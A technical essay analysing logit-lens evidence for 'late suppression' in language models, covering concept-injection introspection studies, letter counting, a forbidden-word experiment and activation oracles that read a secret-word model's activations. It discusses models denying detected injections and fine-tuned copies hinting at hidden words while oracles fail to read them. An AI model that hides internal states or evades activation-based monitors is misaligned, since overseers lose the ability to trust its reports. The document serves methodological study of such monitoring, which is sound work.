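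The same reasoning applies to the runs without injection, where " no" ends with about 99% of the probability. Under pure flattening, " no" would have had more than 99% at the peak, so "yes" could not have risen visibly, but it did in vgel's uninjected run.

The last layers, or the lens's reading of the state before them, must therefore favour "no" over "yes" in a way that a change of scale alone can't explain. Flattening may still contribute. A pull toward common words may also contribute, because "no" is more common than "yes". The published curves don't include other common words, which would reveal such a pull.

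### The fall also happens without an injection

vgel found that "yes" fell in the last two layers in every scenario, including the one without an injection. In that case "no" is the correct answer, so the fall corrects an error. A fixed offset against "yes" would produce the fall in both kinds of run without responding to the injection at all.

An offset of 5 logits would be enough to give the published output figures:

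| | P(yes) with injection | P(yes) without injection | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the offset | 99.0% | 54.5% | 4.4 |
| After the offset | 39.9% | 0.8% | 4.4 |

The top row is hypothetical, and the calculation treats each published average as a single run. It shows that P(yes) can fall by 59 points while the evidence that distinguishes injected from uninjected runs stays the same. Accuracy, averaged equally over the two kinds of run, falls only from 72.2% to 69.6%, because the offset causes more missed injections but fewer false alarms.

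Pearson-Vogel and colleagues offer three hypotheses about the cause, none of which they test directly:

- Training on human feedback may have penalised claims of unusual abilities or self-awareness.
- Ordinary training text may make such claims improbable, because it rarely describes AI systems that can introspect.
- The question may be so unfamiliar that the model falls back on a cautious "no".

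All three could make a model favor "no" on this kind of question, whether or not anyone has injected a concept. They could explain why a model might deny an injection without requiring a component that hides detected injections.

### The fall in mutual information

A second measurement also falls in the last layers, and an offset against "yes" can't explain it because the answers are digits. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues gave the model a numbered list of nine concepts plus "no injection" and asked which one they had injected. They then calculated the mutual information between the injected concept and the model's prediction:

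mutual information = H(prediction) − H(prediction | injected concept)

H is entropy in bits. The value is zero if the predictions are unrelated to the injected concept, and log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits, if they identify it perfectly. It peaked at layers 61–62 in the lens readout and then dropped. The paper's headline figure of 1.05 bits for the prompt with the explanation comes from layer 62, so it describes an intermediate readout rather than the model's actual answers.

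The researchers computed this figure from the probabilities of the digits, not from the most probable digit. They dropped the "no injection" option and rescaled the other nine probabilities to sum to 1. This largely removes the effect of any late shift toward "no injection", but not the effect of flattening.

If the model always gives the correct concept a 90% probability and divides the rest equally among the other eight, the mutual information is 2.40 bits. Halving all the logit differences lowers the correct concept's probability to 51.5% and the mutual information to 0.71 bits, although the correct concept still ranks first. A calculation that used only the top-ranked concept would give 3.17 bits both before and after the halving.

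A late preference for certain digits could also lower the measured mutual information. The researchers shuffled the list five times per trial, so a model that came to favor "1" would spread its predictions over whichever concepts were in that position. One could separate these causes from a real loss of information by fitting a scale factor to the digits' logits between layer 62 and the output, and by recalculating the mutual information from the top digit.

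The replications on larger models have the same limitation. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues report a drop in the final layers of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, but their layer-by-layer curves for these models show mutual information, not P(yes). Both models have 80 layers, and mutual information is highest at layer 78, at 0.92 and 1.19 bits.

With the explanation in the prompt, Qwen-72B's output reached an accuracy of 88.6%. Llama-70B's reached only 37.9%, mainly because its rate of false alarms rose to 97%. Llama-70B's last layers therefore don't make it deny injected thoughts in general.

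Even a real loss of information about the concept wouldn't show that the last layers suppress detection. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) point out in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* that an injected concept can still affect a model that doesn't recognise it as injected. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit, and in their results mutual information was highest under a prompt where detection was at chance.

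### Trials that end in a denial

Lederman and Mahowald looked for the same late fall in two much larger models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They plotted the ratio p(yes)/p(no), whose logarithm is the log-odds, and included only coherent answers that denied an injection. In the middle layers, the ratio was often 10 to 1,000 times as high as in runs without an injection (2.3 to 6.9 higher in log-odds), but it fell in the late layers. They conclude that detection is more robust than the models' answers suggest.

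The size of the effect is uncertain because the two reported ranges don't overlap. An appendix to the paper gives the increase on the same kind of trial as between a million and a trillion times the control value, or 13.8 to 27.6 in log-odds.

The ratio of "yes" to "no" can be high relative to control even when "no" is ahead. If "no" leads by 9 logits without an injection and by 4 with one, the ratio rises about 150-fold. An increase of 10 to 1,000 times could therefore occur because the usual lead for "no" shrank, and the late fall would then be that lead widening again.

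The control questions are evidence against this account. Lederman and Mahowald asked 20 plain questions, such as whether Australia is larger than Asia, and applied the lens to the ones the models normally answered "no". Compression should have shrunk the lead of "no" on these questions too, raising p(yes)/p(no). Instead, injection left the ratio at or below its normal value in most layers.

The comparison is not like for like, however, and neither is a comparison with Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' results.

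| | Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | Lederman and Mahowald, denials | Lederman and Mahowald, control questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector active while the model answers | No | Yes | Yes |
| Concepts | 9 | 50 | The 10 that each model detected most often |
| Prompt | Describes injection and starts the answer | Describes injection and leaves the answer open | Plain question |
| Trials in the layer curve | All | Only coherent denials | Questions with a normal answer of "no" |
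| Quantity plotted | P(yes) | p(yes)/p(no) | p(yes)/p(no) |

Part of the late fall comes from selecting trials by their outcome. Every selected trial ends with a denial, which keeps the final ratio low, but nothing similar restricts the ratio in the middle layers. The plot leaves out trials with a high ratio in the middle layers and a "yes" at the end. Plotting all trials would show how much of the fall remains without this selection.

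An active vector stays in the residual stream at the position where the lens reads it, so any part of the vector that points toward "yes" or "no" also affects the readout directly. The control questions don't fully account for this, because they used different concepts.

The plain questions also lack the experimental setting of the detection question, and that setting makes a steered model more likely to say "yes". Lederman and Mahowald kept the setting and asked Qwen3 about impossible things. With the injection at layer 30 and the highest strength, the model claimed to feel that it had hands in 29% of coherent answers, and in 16.3% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It said "yes" more often to the detection question than to these questions, but some of the rise in the middle layers may still come from this effect of the setting, and a lens curve for the cow question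 would show how much.

The conflict with compression may also depend on the layer. Sridharan measured gaps at the output, where injection tended to shrink them, while Lederman and Mahowald's result covers most of the earlier layers. They note that some injections raised the ratio modestly later in the network. Compression could therefore affect the final answer without explaining the high ratios in the middle layers.

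### Features that say "no" by default

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) found components in Gemma 3 27B that promote "No" on the detection question. They used transcoders, networks that split an MLP block's output into separate features, and scored each feature by its direct logit attribution to "Yes" minus that to "No". They treated the 200 features with the most negative scores as candidate "gates". Many of these are most active when nothing is injected and become less active as the injection gets stronger. Features in earlier layers respond to the injected vector and suppress the gates.

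To test the gates, Macar and colleagues injected a concept but reset only the gates to their values from a run without an injection. Detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. In the opposite test, they ran the model without an injection but gave the gates their values from injected runs, and the model reported an injection up to 25.1% of the time. Some effect was likely, because they had chosen the gates for their direct push toward "No". But the 200 features with the strongest push toward "Yes" had no meaningful effect in the same tests, so a strong direct push alone doesn't guarantee an effect.

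The gates fit several facts about Qwen's late fall. They are identifiable components in the later layers that favour "No" over "Yes", and they act without an injection, so they could lower "yes" in both kinds of run. The text that most activates the strongest gate includes ordinary refusals and product questions answered with "No", so this gate appears to represent negative answers in general rather than a rule against reporting injections.

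The gates' depth fits the late fall less well. Most gates lie in layers 45–61 of Gemma's 62, and the strongest is in layer 45, about 73% of the way through. The same depth in Qwen-32B is around layer 46 or 47, just before "yes" starts to rise. Gates there could delay or limit the rise, but only gates in the last few layers could produce the fall, which happens 15 layers later.

An injection also weakens the gates, whereas it would strengthen a mechanism that hides it. The gates should therefore push less against "yes" when there is something to detect. If they cause the late fall, the log-odds of "yes" should fall less with an injection than without one, apart from any flattening. A missed injection would then mean that the default "no" did not weaken enough.

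Other results from Gemma support the idea that later training creates this default. The base model reported an injection in 42.3% of runs without one and at about the same rate in runs with one. The version trained as an assistant made no false reports with most prompts, and it reported injections more often in runs that had one. The strongest gate also responded much less clearly to injections in the base model. These results favour the first of Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' hypotheses, at least for Gemma.

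Macar and colleagues also removed the directions in Gemma's residual stream that are associated with refusing harmful requests. At a lower injection strength, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. They interpret this as evidence that refusal suppresses true detection. A uniform shift toward "yes" could have a similar effect. Adding 2.7 to the log-odds of "yes" raises a detection rate of 10.8% to 63.8%. The same shift raises a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, close to the measured 0%, to 7.3%. This comparison is rough because the rates are pooled over many concepts, but the result doesn't require a mechanism that acts specifically on detected injections. The gates remained after the removal, so they don't depend on these refusal directions.

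Pearson-Vogel and colleagues call Macar and colleagues' mechanism a plausible counterpart to the late fall they observed, but they haven't tested whether the same features are responsible. A direct test would be to look for features that favour "no" in Qwen's last three MLP blocks and hold them at low values. If these features cause the fall, "yes" should then stay high at the output, including in runs without an injection.

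### The measurement that would decide

For Qwen-32B, the published figures rule out flattening as the only cause and show that "yes" falls with or without an injection. To find out whether an injection strengthens the suppression of "yes", researchers need the log-odds of " yes" against " no" at layer 60 and at the output for every run.

With an injection, "yes" starts from a higher point, so flattening alone would make it fall further. The comparison has to allow for that:

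fall with injection − fall without = (1 − β) × (layer-60 log-odds with injection − without) + s

Here s is the extra push against "yes" that occurs only with an injection. A positive s means the late layers push against "yes" more strongly when there is an injection to report. If s is zero, a fixed offset and flattening are enough to explain the fall. Weakened gates would produce a negative s.

The scale factor β can come from the regression across questions described earlier. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues already have 16 questions with a clear "no" and eight with a clear "yes" for this. These questions should also show whether the lens favours "yes" after the words "The answer is", because their answers begin with the same words.

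The next table combines the published output averages (about −0.4 with an injection and −4.8 without) with two invented sets of values for layer 60. It uses an assumed β of 0.9.

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Layer-60 log-odds with injection | 6 (99.75%) | 9 (99.99%) |
| Layer-60 log-odds without injection | 1 (73%) | 1 (73%) |
| Fall with injection | 6.4 | 9.4 |
| Fall without injection | 5.8 | 5.8 |
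| Extra fall due to flattening | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Extra push, s | 0.1 | 2.8 |

In case A, the late layers affect injected and uninjected runs almost equally. In case B, they lower "yes" by a further 2.8 logits when a concept has been injected. The two cases would look the same on a chart of P(yes).

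## Three other claims of late suppression: letter counting, forbidden words and activation oracles

Three other studies from 2026 claim that a model suppresses a particular answer. One measures the gap between two probabilities, another compares one word's probability under two instructions, and the third measures a word's rank in the vocabulary. None relies on a single probability on one kind of prompt.

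### A widening gap in letter counting

Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, asked models how often a letter occurs in a word, with prompts such as "The number of p's in apple is". They took the most probable next token as the answer. The correct counts 1, 2 and 3 were equally common, so guessing would be right a third of the time. Base models from the Qwen2.5, Llama and Gemma 2 families were right about that often. Qwen2.5-3B nearly always answered "1", while Llama-3.2-3B gave each count about equally often, whatever the word.

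The models' internal states did contain the count. At the word's last token, a simple linear classifier could read it with over 80% accuracy at most layers, including on words for which the model then gave a wrong answer. Datta and colleagues next applied the logit lens to about 100 prompts with wrong answers and tracked

gap = P(model's final answer) − P(correct count)

The gap widened in the last layers, and the researchers call this suppression of the correct answer. The table shows how many percentage points each block widened the gap by, on average.

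| | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Second-to-last MLP block | 4 | about 0 |
| Last attention block | 9 | 0.2 |
| Last MLP block | 8 | 7.5 |

Flattening can't widen this gap. Write o for the model's final answer, c for the correct count and m for the probability-weighted mean logit. The derivative rule from earlier gives

d(gap) / dβ = P(o) × (z(o) − m) − P(c) × (z(c) − m)

The final answer, o, is the top token at the output. Flattening preserves order, so under pure flattening o would also have been the top token at the earlier layer. P(o) is then larger than P(c), and z(o) − m is positive and larger than z(c) − m. The derivative of the gap with respect to β is therefore positive, so lowering β narrows the gap. Since the gap narrows on every prompt, the average gap narrows too.

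Sharpening does the reverse and always widens the gap. A rise in the wrong answer can also widen it. Suppose that only the three counts have any probability, the correct count is 2, and "1" leads "2" by 0.5 logits and leads "3" by 1 logit. Then three different changes can each widen the gap by 17 points, as Qwen's last layer did.

| | Before | All differences × 1.75 | "1" raised by 0.42 | "2" lowered by 0.51 |
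|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(1), the model's answer | 50.6% | 62.9% | 61.0% | 57.7% |
| P(2), the correct count | 30.7% | 26.2% | 24.3% | 21.0% |
| P(3) | 18.6% | 10.9% | 14.7% | 21.2% |
| Gap | 19.9 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 36.7 |
| Log-odds, "2" against "3" | 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.5 | −0.01 |

Only the last column contains a push against the correct count. Another figure in the paper suggests that much of the widening gap in Qwen came from a rise in the wrong answer's probability. The last layer reportedly raised the probability of "1" by about 30%. If this means percentage points, the correct count must have gained about 13 points in the same layer, because the gap widened by only 17. We can't draw that conclusion if the 30% is a relative increase.

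The choice of prompts also guarantees part of the result. The model ends up preferring a wrong count on every prompt in the lens analysis, so the gap must end above zero. If all three counts have almost no probability in the early layers, as usually happens under the lens, the gap has to open in some later layer, and only the location of that layer is informative. Qwen's tendency to answer "1" makes this selection problem worse. A constant push toward "1" lowers the probability of the correct count when that count is 2 or 3. It would raise that probability when the correct count is 1, but the analysis leaves out those prompts.

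Datta and colleagues don't report that the correct count led at any layer under the lens. Their evidence that the model "computes" the answer comes from the classifiers, which learn their own direction for each count and so can detect information that the unembedding never turns into a high logit. Classifier accuracy for Qwen2.5-3B was also lower at the end of the prompt, where the model has to produce its answer, than at the word itself, and it stayed below 80%. If the wrong answer, "1", led from the moment the counts became probable, the last layers extended an existing lead.

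Activation patching gives the paper's most direct evidence of a push. Datta and colleagues ran the model on an altered prompt and inserted activations from the original one. They measured the correct count's logit minus the average logit of the two leading wrong tokens. Inserting the output of one late attention head in Qwen2.5-3B reduced this margin by 10–15% of the difference between the two runs. But they kept only prompts where the original margin was positive, so this result and the lens curves come from different selections of prompts. The margin can also be positive when a wrong token has the highest logit. For example, if the correct count's logit is 2.5 and the wrong tokens' logits are 3 and 1, the margin is 0.5.

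The log-odds of the correct count against the third count, which is neither correct nor the model's answer, would distinguish the three explanations. If they fall between the state before the last layer and the output, something suppressed the correct count. If they stay the same, the wrong answer rose. If they move away from zero in proportion to their size, the last layer sharpened the distribution. For Qwen's usual error, the two tokens are "2" and "3". Each is correct on some prompts, so averaging over both kinds of prompt would cancel a general preference for the more common digit.

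### One word under two instructions

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) compared how Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 28-layer model, handles the same word with and without a ban on it. The study used 2,500 questions with one obvious answer, such as "The largest planet in our solar system is". One prompt asks for a one-word answer, and the other adds an instruction not to use the word "Jupiter". Rana calls the word's probability without the ban its semantic pressure. Under the ban, the forbidden word still appeared in 5.4% of sampled answers when the pressure was below 0.2 and in 43.9% when it was at least 0.8.

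The next table covers the 903 questions with a pressure of at least 0.8. It shows the word's probability at the output and the change in its log-odds against all other tokens together. (The log-odds treat each average as a single question.)

| | Without the ban | With the ban | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model avoided the word (465 questions) | 0.93 | 0.22 | −3.9 |
| Model used the word (438 questions) | 0.94 | 0.86 | −0.9 |

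Rana's claim doesn't depend on a fall along one curve. The forbidden word becomes probable only in the late layers, with or without the ban, and the ban limits how far its probability rises when the model complies.

Comparing the same token across two runs is a stronger control than using a matched token, which is a different word with its own unembedding vector. The token's frequency, its spellings and any constant bias of the lens toward it are the same in both runs. A fixed offset or a constant frequency pull therefore lowers "Jupiter" in both runs and can't produce a difference between them.

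The ban could still make the model flatten its output more on one prompt than on the other. But flattening can't be the whole explanation for the questions where the model complied, because the order of the answers changed. The word had at least 80% of the probability without the ban and almost certainly ranked first, but with the ban a different answer was most probable. Where the model disobeyed, the word stayed first, and flattening alone could account for the drop from 0.94 to 0.86.

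Comparing the table's two rows with each other is less reliable. Rana points out that the model can use the word only if the word's probability under the ban is high, so part of the contrast between 0.22 and 0.86 follows from the definition of failure. Combining the rows removes this problem. Across all 903 questions, the ban lowered the word's average probability from 0.93 to 0.53.

The two prompts also differ in whether they mention the word at all, since only one of them contains it. A head like L10H7 in GPT-2 Small, which lowers the probability of words that already occur in the text, might lower "Jupiter" whether or not the prompt forbids it. Other heads might copy the word and raise its probability. The ban did raise the word's probability in 27.2% of the failures and 12.8% of the successes. A third prompt that mentions the word without forbidding it, such as one saying that "Jupiter"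 has seven letters, would separate the effect of the mention from that of the ban.

### Less support or more suppression

Rana then used direct logit attribution to find which components make the difference. For the high-pressure questions with the ban, the last layer contributed the following to the forbidden word's logit:

| | MLP block | Attention block |
|---|---|---|
| Model avoided the word | +9.66 | −1.18 |
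| Model used the word | +12.43 | −0.78 |

Without the ban, the contributions are nearly identical for the two groups. With it, they differ by 3.2 logits, of which 2.8 come from the MLP block. That block raises the word's logit in both groups, but by less when the model complies. The other 0.4 comes from attention, which lowers the word's logit more when the model complies. Most of the apparent suppression in this layer is therefore weaker promotion.

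A larger normalization divisor can't be the only cause. It would shrink both contributions by the same factor, but in the successes the MLP contribution is 22% smaller and the attention contribution is 51% larger. Another limitation is that the attribution covers only one token's raw logit. If the MLP block's contributions to "Saturn" and every other planet were also 2.8 logits smaller, "Jupiter" would have lost nothing relative to them. Repeating the attribution for other plausible answers to the same question and subtracting their average would show how much of the change is specific to the forbidden word.

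An intervention supports the claim that the late layers act on the ban. For 250 questions spread evenly over the pressure levels, Rana copied the residual stream from the run without the ban into the run with it, at the position where the answer begins and after one layer at a time. Copying it after layer 27, the last layer, reproduces the output without the ban, so the word's probability rises by 0.38 in the successes, which is the full effect of the ban on them.

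Replacing the state after layer 25 instead recovers at most 0.07. Layers 26 and 27 then start from a state unaffected by the ban, but they can still attend to the ban at earlier positions in the prompt, and they recreate more than 80% of its effect. This is better evidence of a late push that depends on the input than any of the layer curves, although it doesn't identify a single responsible component. Replacing one layer's attention output alone never changed the probability by more than 0.10.

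The first version of Rana's paper had a readout artefact at the last layer, where late falls occur. Its code applied the final normalization twice there, so the last point of each curve came from a different formula than the others. Rana reran every experiment, and the corrected code checks that the lens at the last layer matches the model's output. Datta and colleagues avoid the same mistake by normalizing only states that the model has not already normalized.

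The correction also removed a proposed explanation for the failures. The first version attributed 87.5% of them to a pattern in which the model attends more to the forbidden word than to "do not". The rerun found this pattern in 89.6% of failures, but also in 92.6% of successes, so the pattern can't explain why the model fails.

### Rank in activation oracles

Activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, tested whether such an oracle reads a model better when it is trained on that model's activations. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to play a guessing game in which each copy had a secret word ("leaf", "moon", "wave", "flag" or "book") and learned to hint at it without saying it. They then trained a separate oracle on each copy's activations, and a base oracle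 on the original model's activations.

The oracles became worse at naming the word from their own training. On activations from copies that were giving hints, the base oracle named the secret word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on a copy with a different secret word named it 71% of the time, and those trained on a copy with the same word only 35%. Counting close associates of the secret word as correct raises the last figure to 51%.

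To find where in the oracle this happens, Bersia and Gaintseva applied the lens at each layer and compared the word's rank in the fine-tuned oracle with its rank in the base oracle:

relative rank = log₁₀ (rank in fine-tuned oracle / rank in base oracle)

Zero means no difference, and 1 means a rank ten times worse. The value stays small in the early layers and grows sharply in the late ones. The table shows some of the ranks at layer 33 of 36 for copies trained to give helpful hints. "Off-topic" activations come from unrelated requests, such as multiplying 15 by 27.

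| | Base oracle | Oracles trained on other words | Oracle trained on this word |
|---|---|---|---|
| "leaf", during hints | 3 | 15–367 | 8,788 |
| "moon", during hints | 1 | 1–29 | 267 |
| "leaf", off-topic | 61,700 | 61,400–87,100 | 100,500 |
| "moon", off-topic | 4,015 | 3,332–7,360 | 23,400 |

Flattening preserves the order of tokens, so it can't move "leaf" from 3rd place to 8,788th. But a token's rank also depends on the logits of all the other tokens, so "leaf" can fall in rank even if its own logit stays the same. For example, a pull toward frequent words can lift thousands of them above "leaf". When the oracles trained on "book", "flag" and "moon" read hints, the word each was trained on typically ranks second at the output, so the rise of a single other token could explain those cases.

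The oracles trained on other words help to rule out a pull toward common words, which should not lower a different word in each oracle. These oracles rank "leaf" lower than the base oracle does, which suggests that training on any of these copies does some general damage. But the leaf oracle ranks "leaf" far lower still, while ranking "moon" 29th. The moon oracle ranks "leaf" 68th and "moon" 267th.

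A copy with both secret words gives an even closer comparison, because the two oracles read the same activations. During hints, the leaf oracle gave "moon" 23.9% and "leaf" 1.1% on average, a ratio of about 22 to 1. The moon oracle gave them 14.3% and 6.9%, or about 2 to 1. The base oracle's ratio was about 5 to 1, so the leaf and moon oracles each moved away from the word in their own training.

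Bersia and Gaintseva checked entropy separately to see whether the oracles had merely become less certain, and the results were mixed. For copies trained to refuse questions about the word, entropy on hints fell from 3.8 nats in the base oracle to about 0.9 in the fine-tuned oracles. But the blind spot is weak for these copies, since oracles trained on the same word did about as well as the others. For the helpful copies, where the blind spot is strong, entropy on hints rose from 1.9 nats in the base oracle to 2.5 in oracles trained on other words and 3.1 in those trained on the same word. Greater uncertainty may therefore explain part of the failure, but the ranks show that it doesn't explain all of it.

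### What the off-topic control leaves open

Bersia and Gaintseva use off-topic activations as a negative control, and the relative rank stays close to zero at most layers. This seems to show that an oracle avoids its word only when the activations are on topic, which would be evidence against a fixed offset.

The scale of the measure weakens this conclusion. The base oracle already ranks "leaf" about 61,700th of 151,936 tokens on off-topic activations, so no oracle can rank it more than 2.5 times worse. The relative rank therefore can't exceed 0.39 there, but it reaches 3.5 during hints. A fixed push against "leaf" would barely show in the off-topic curve even if it were just as strong.

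"Moon" starts higher, so it has more room to fall. The moon oracle ranks it about six times worse than the base oracle does, and at least three times worse than any oracle trained on another word. At layer 33, each of the five fine-tuned oracles ranks its own word lower than the other four do, even on off-topic activations from the helpful copies. A fixed offset against the oracle's own word would produce this pattern.

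Off-topic activations also contain information about the secret word. A linear classifier could identify from them which word a copy had been trained on, with at least 98% accuracy. An oracle might identify its own copy in the same way and respond to that. Activations from the original model, which has no secret word, would make a cleaner control.

The rank curves are also a poor guide to where the cause lies. Bersia and Gaintseva removed the fine-tuning from six layers of an oracle at a time and measured the probability of its own word during hints. Removing it from layers 18–23 multiplied this probability by 1.5 to 3.0, depending on the word, while removing it from the last six layers multiplied it by only 0.8 to 1.1. The word's rank falls behind mainly in the late layers, but the fine-tuning of the middle layers is largely responsible. The test used only 20 sets of activations per word.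 It also didn't check whether other words recovered, so some of the gain may come from the oracle reading activations better in general.

Using logits instead of ranks would remove both the ceiling and the dependence on rivals such as "tree". For each set of activations, researchers could subtract the average logit of the other four secret words from the secret word's logit, then compare this margin between the oracle trained on that word and the other oracles. If the margin is equally low for hints and for activations from the original model, the oracle has a fixed offset against its own word. If it is much lower for hints, the suppression depends on the activations the oracle is given.
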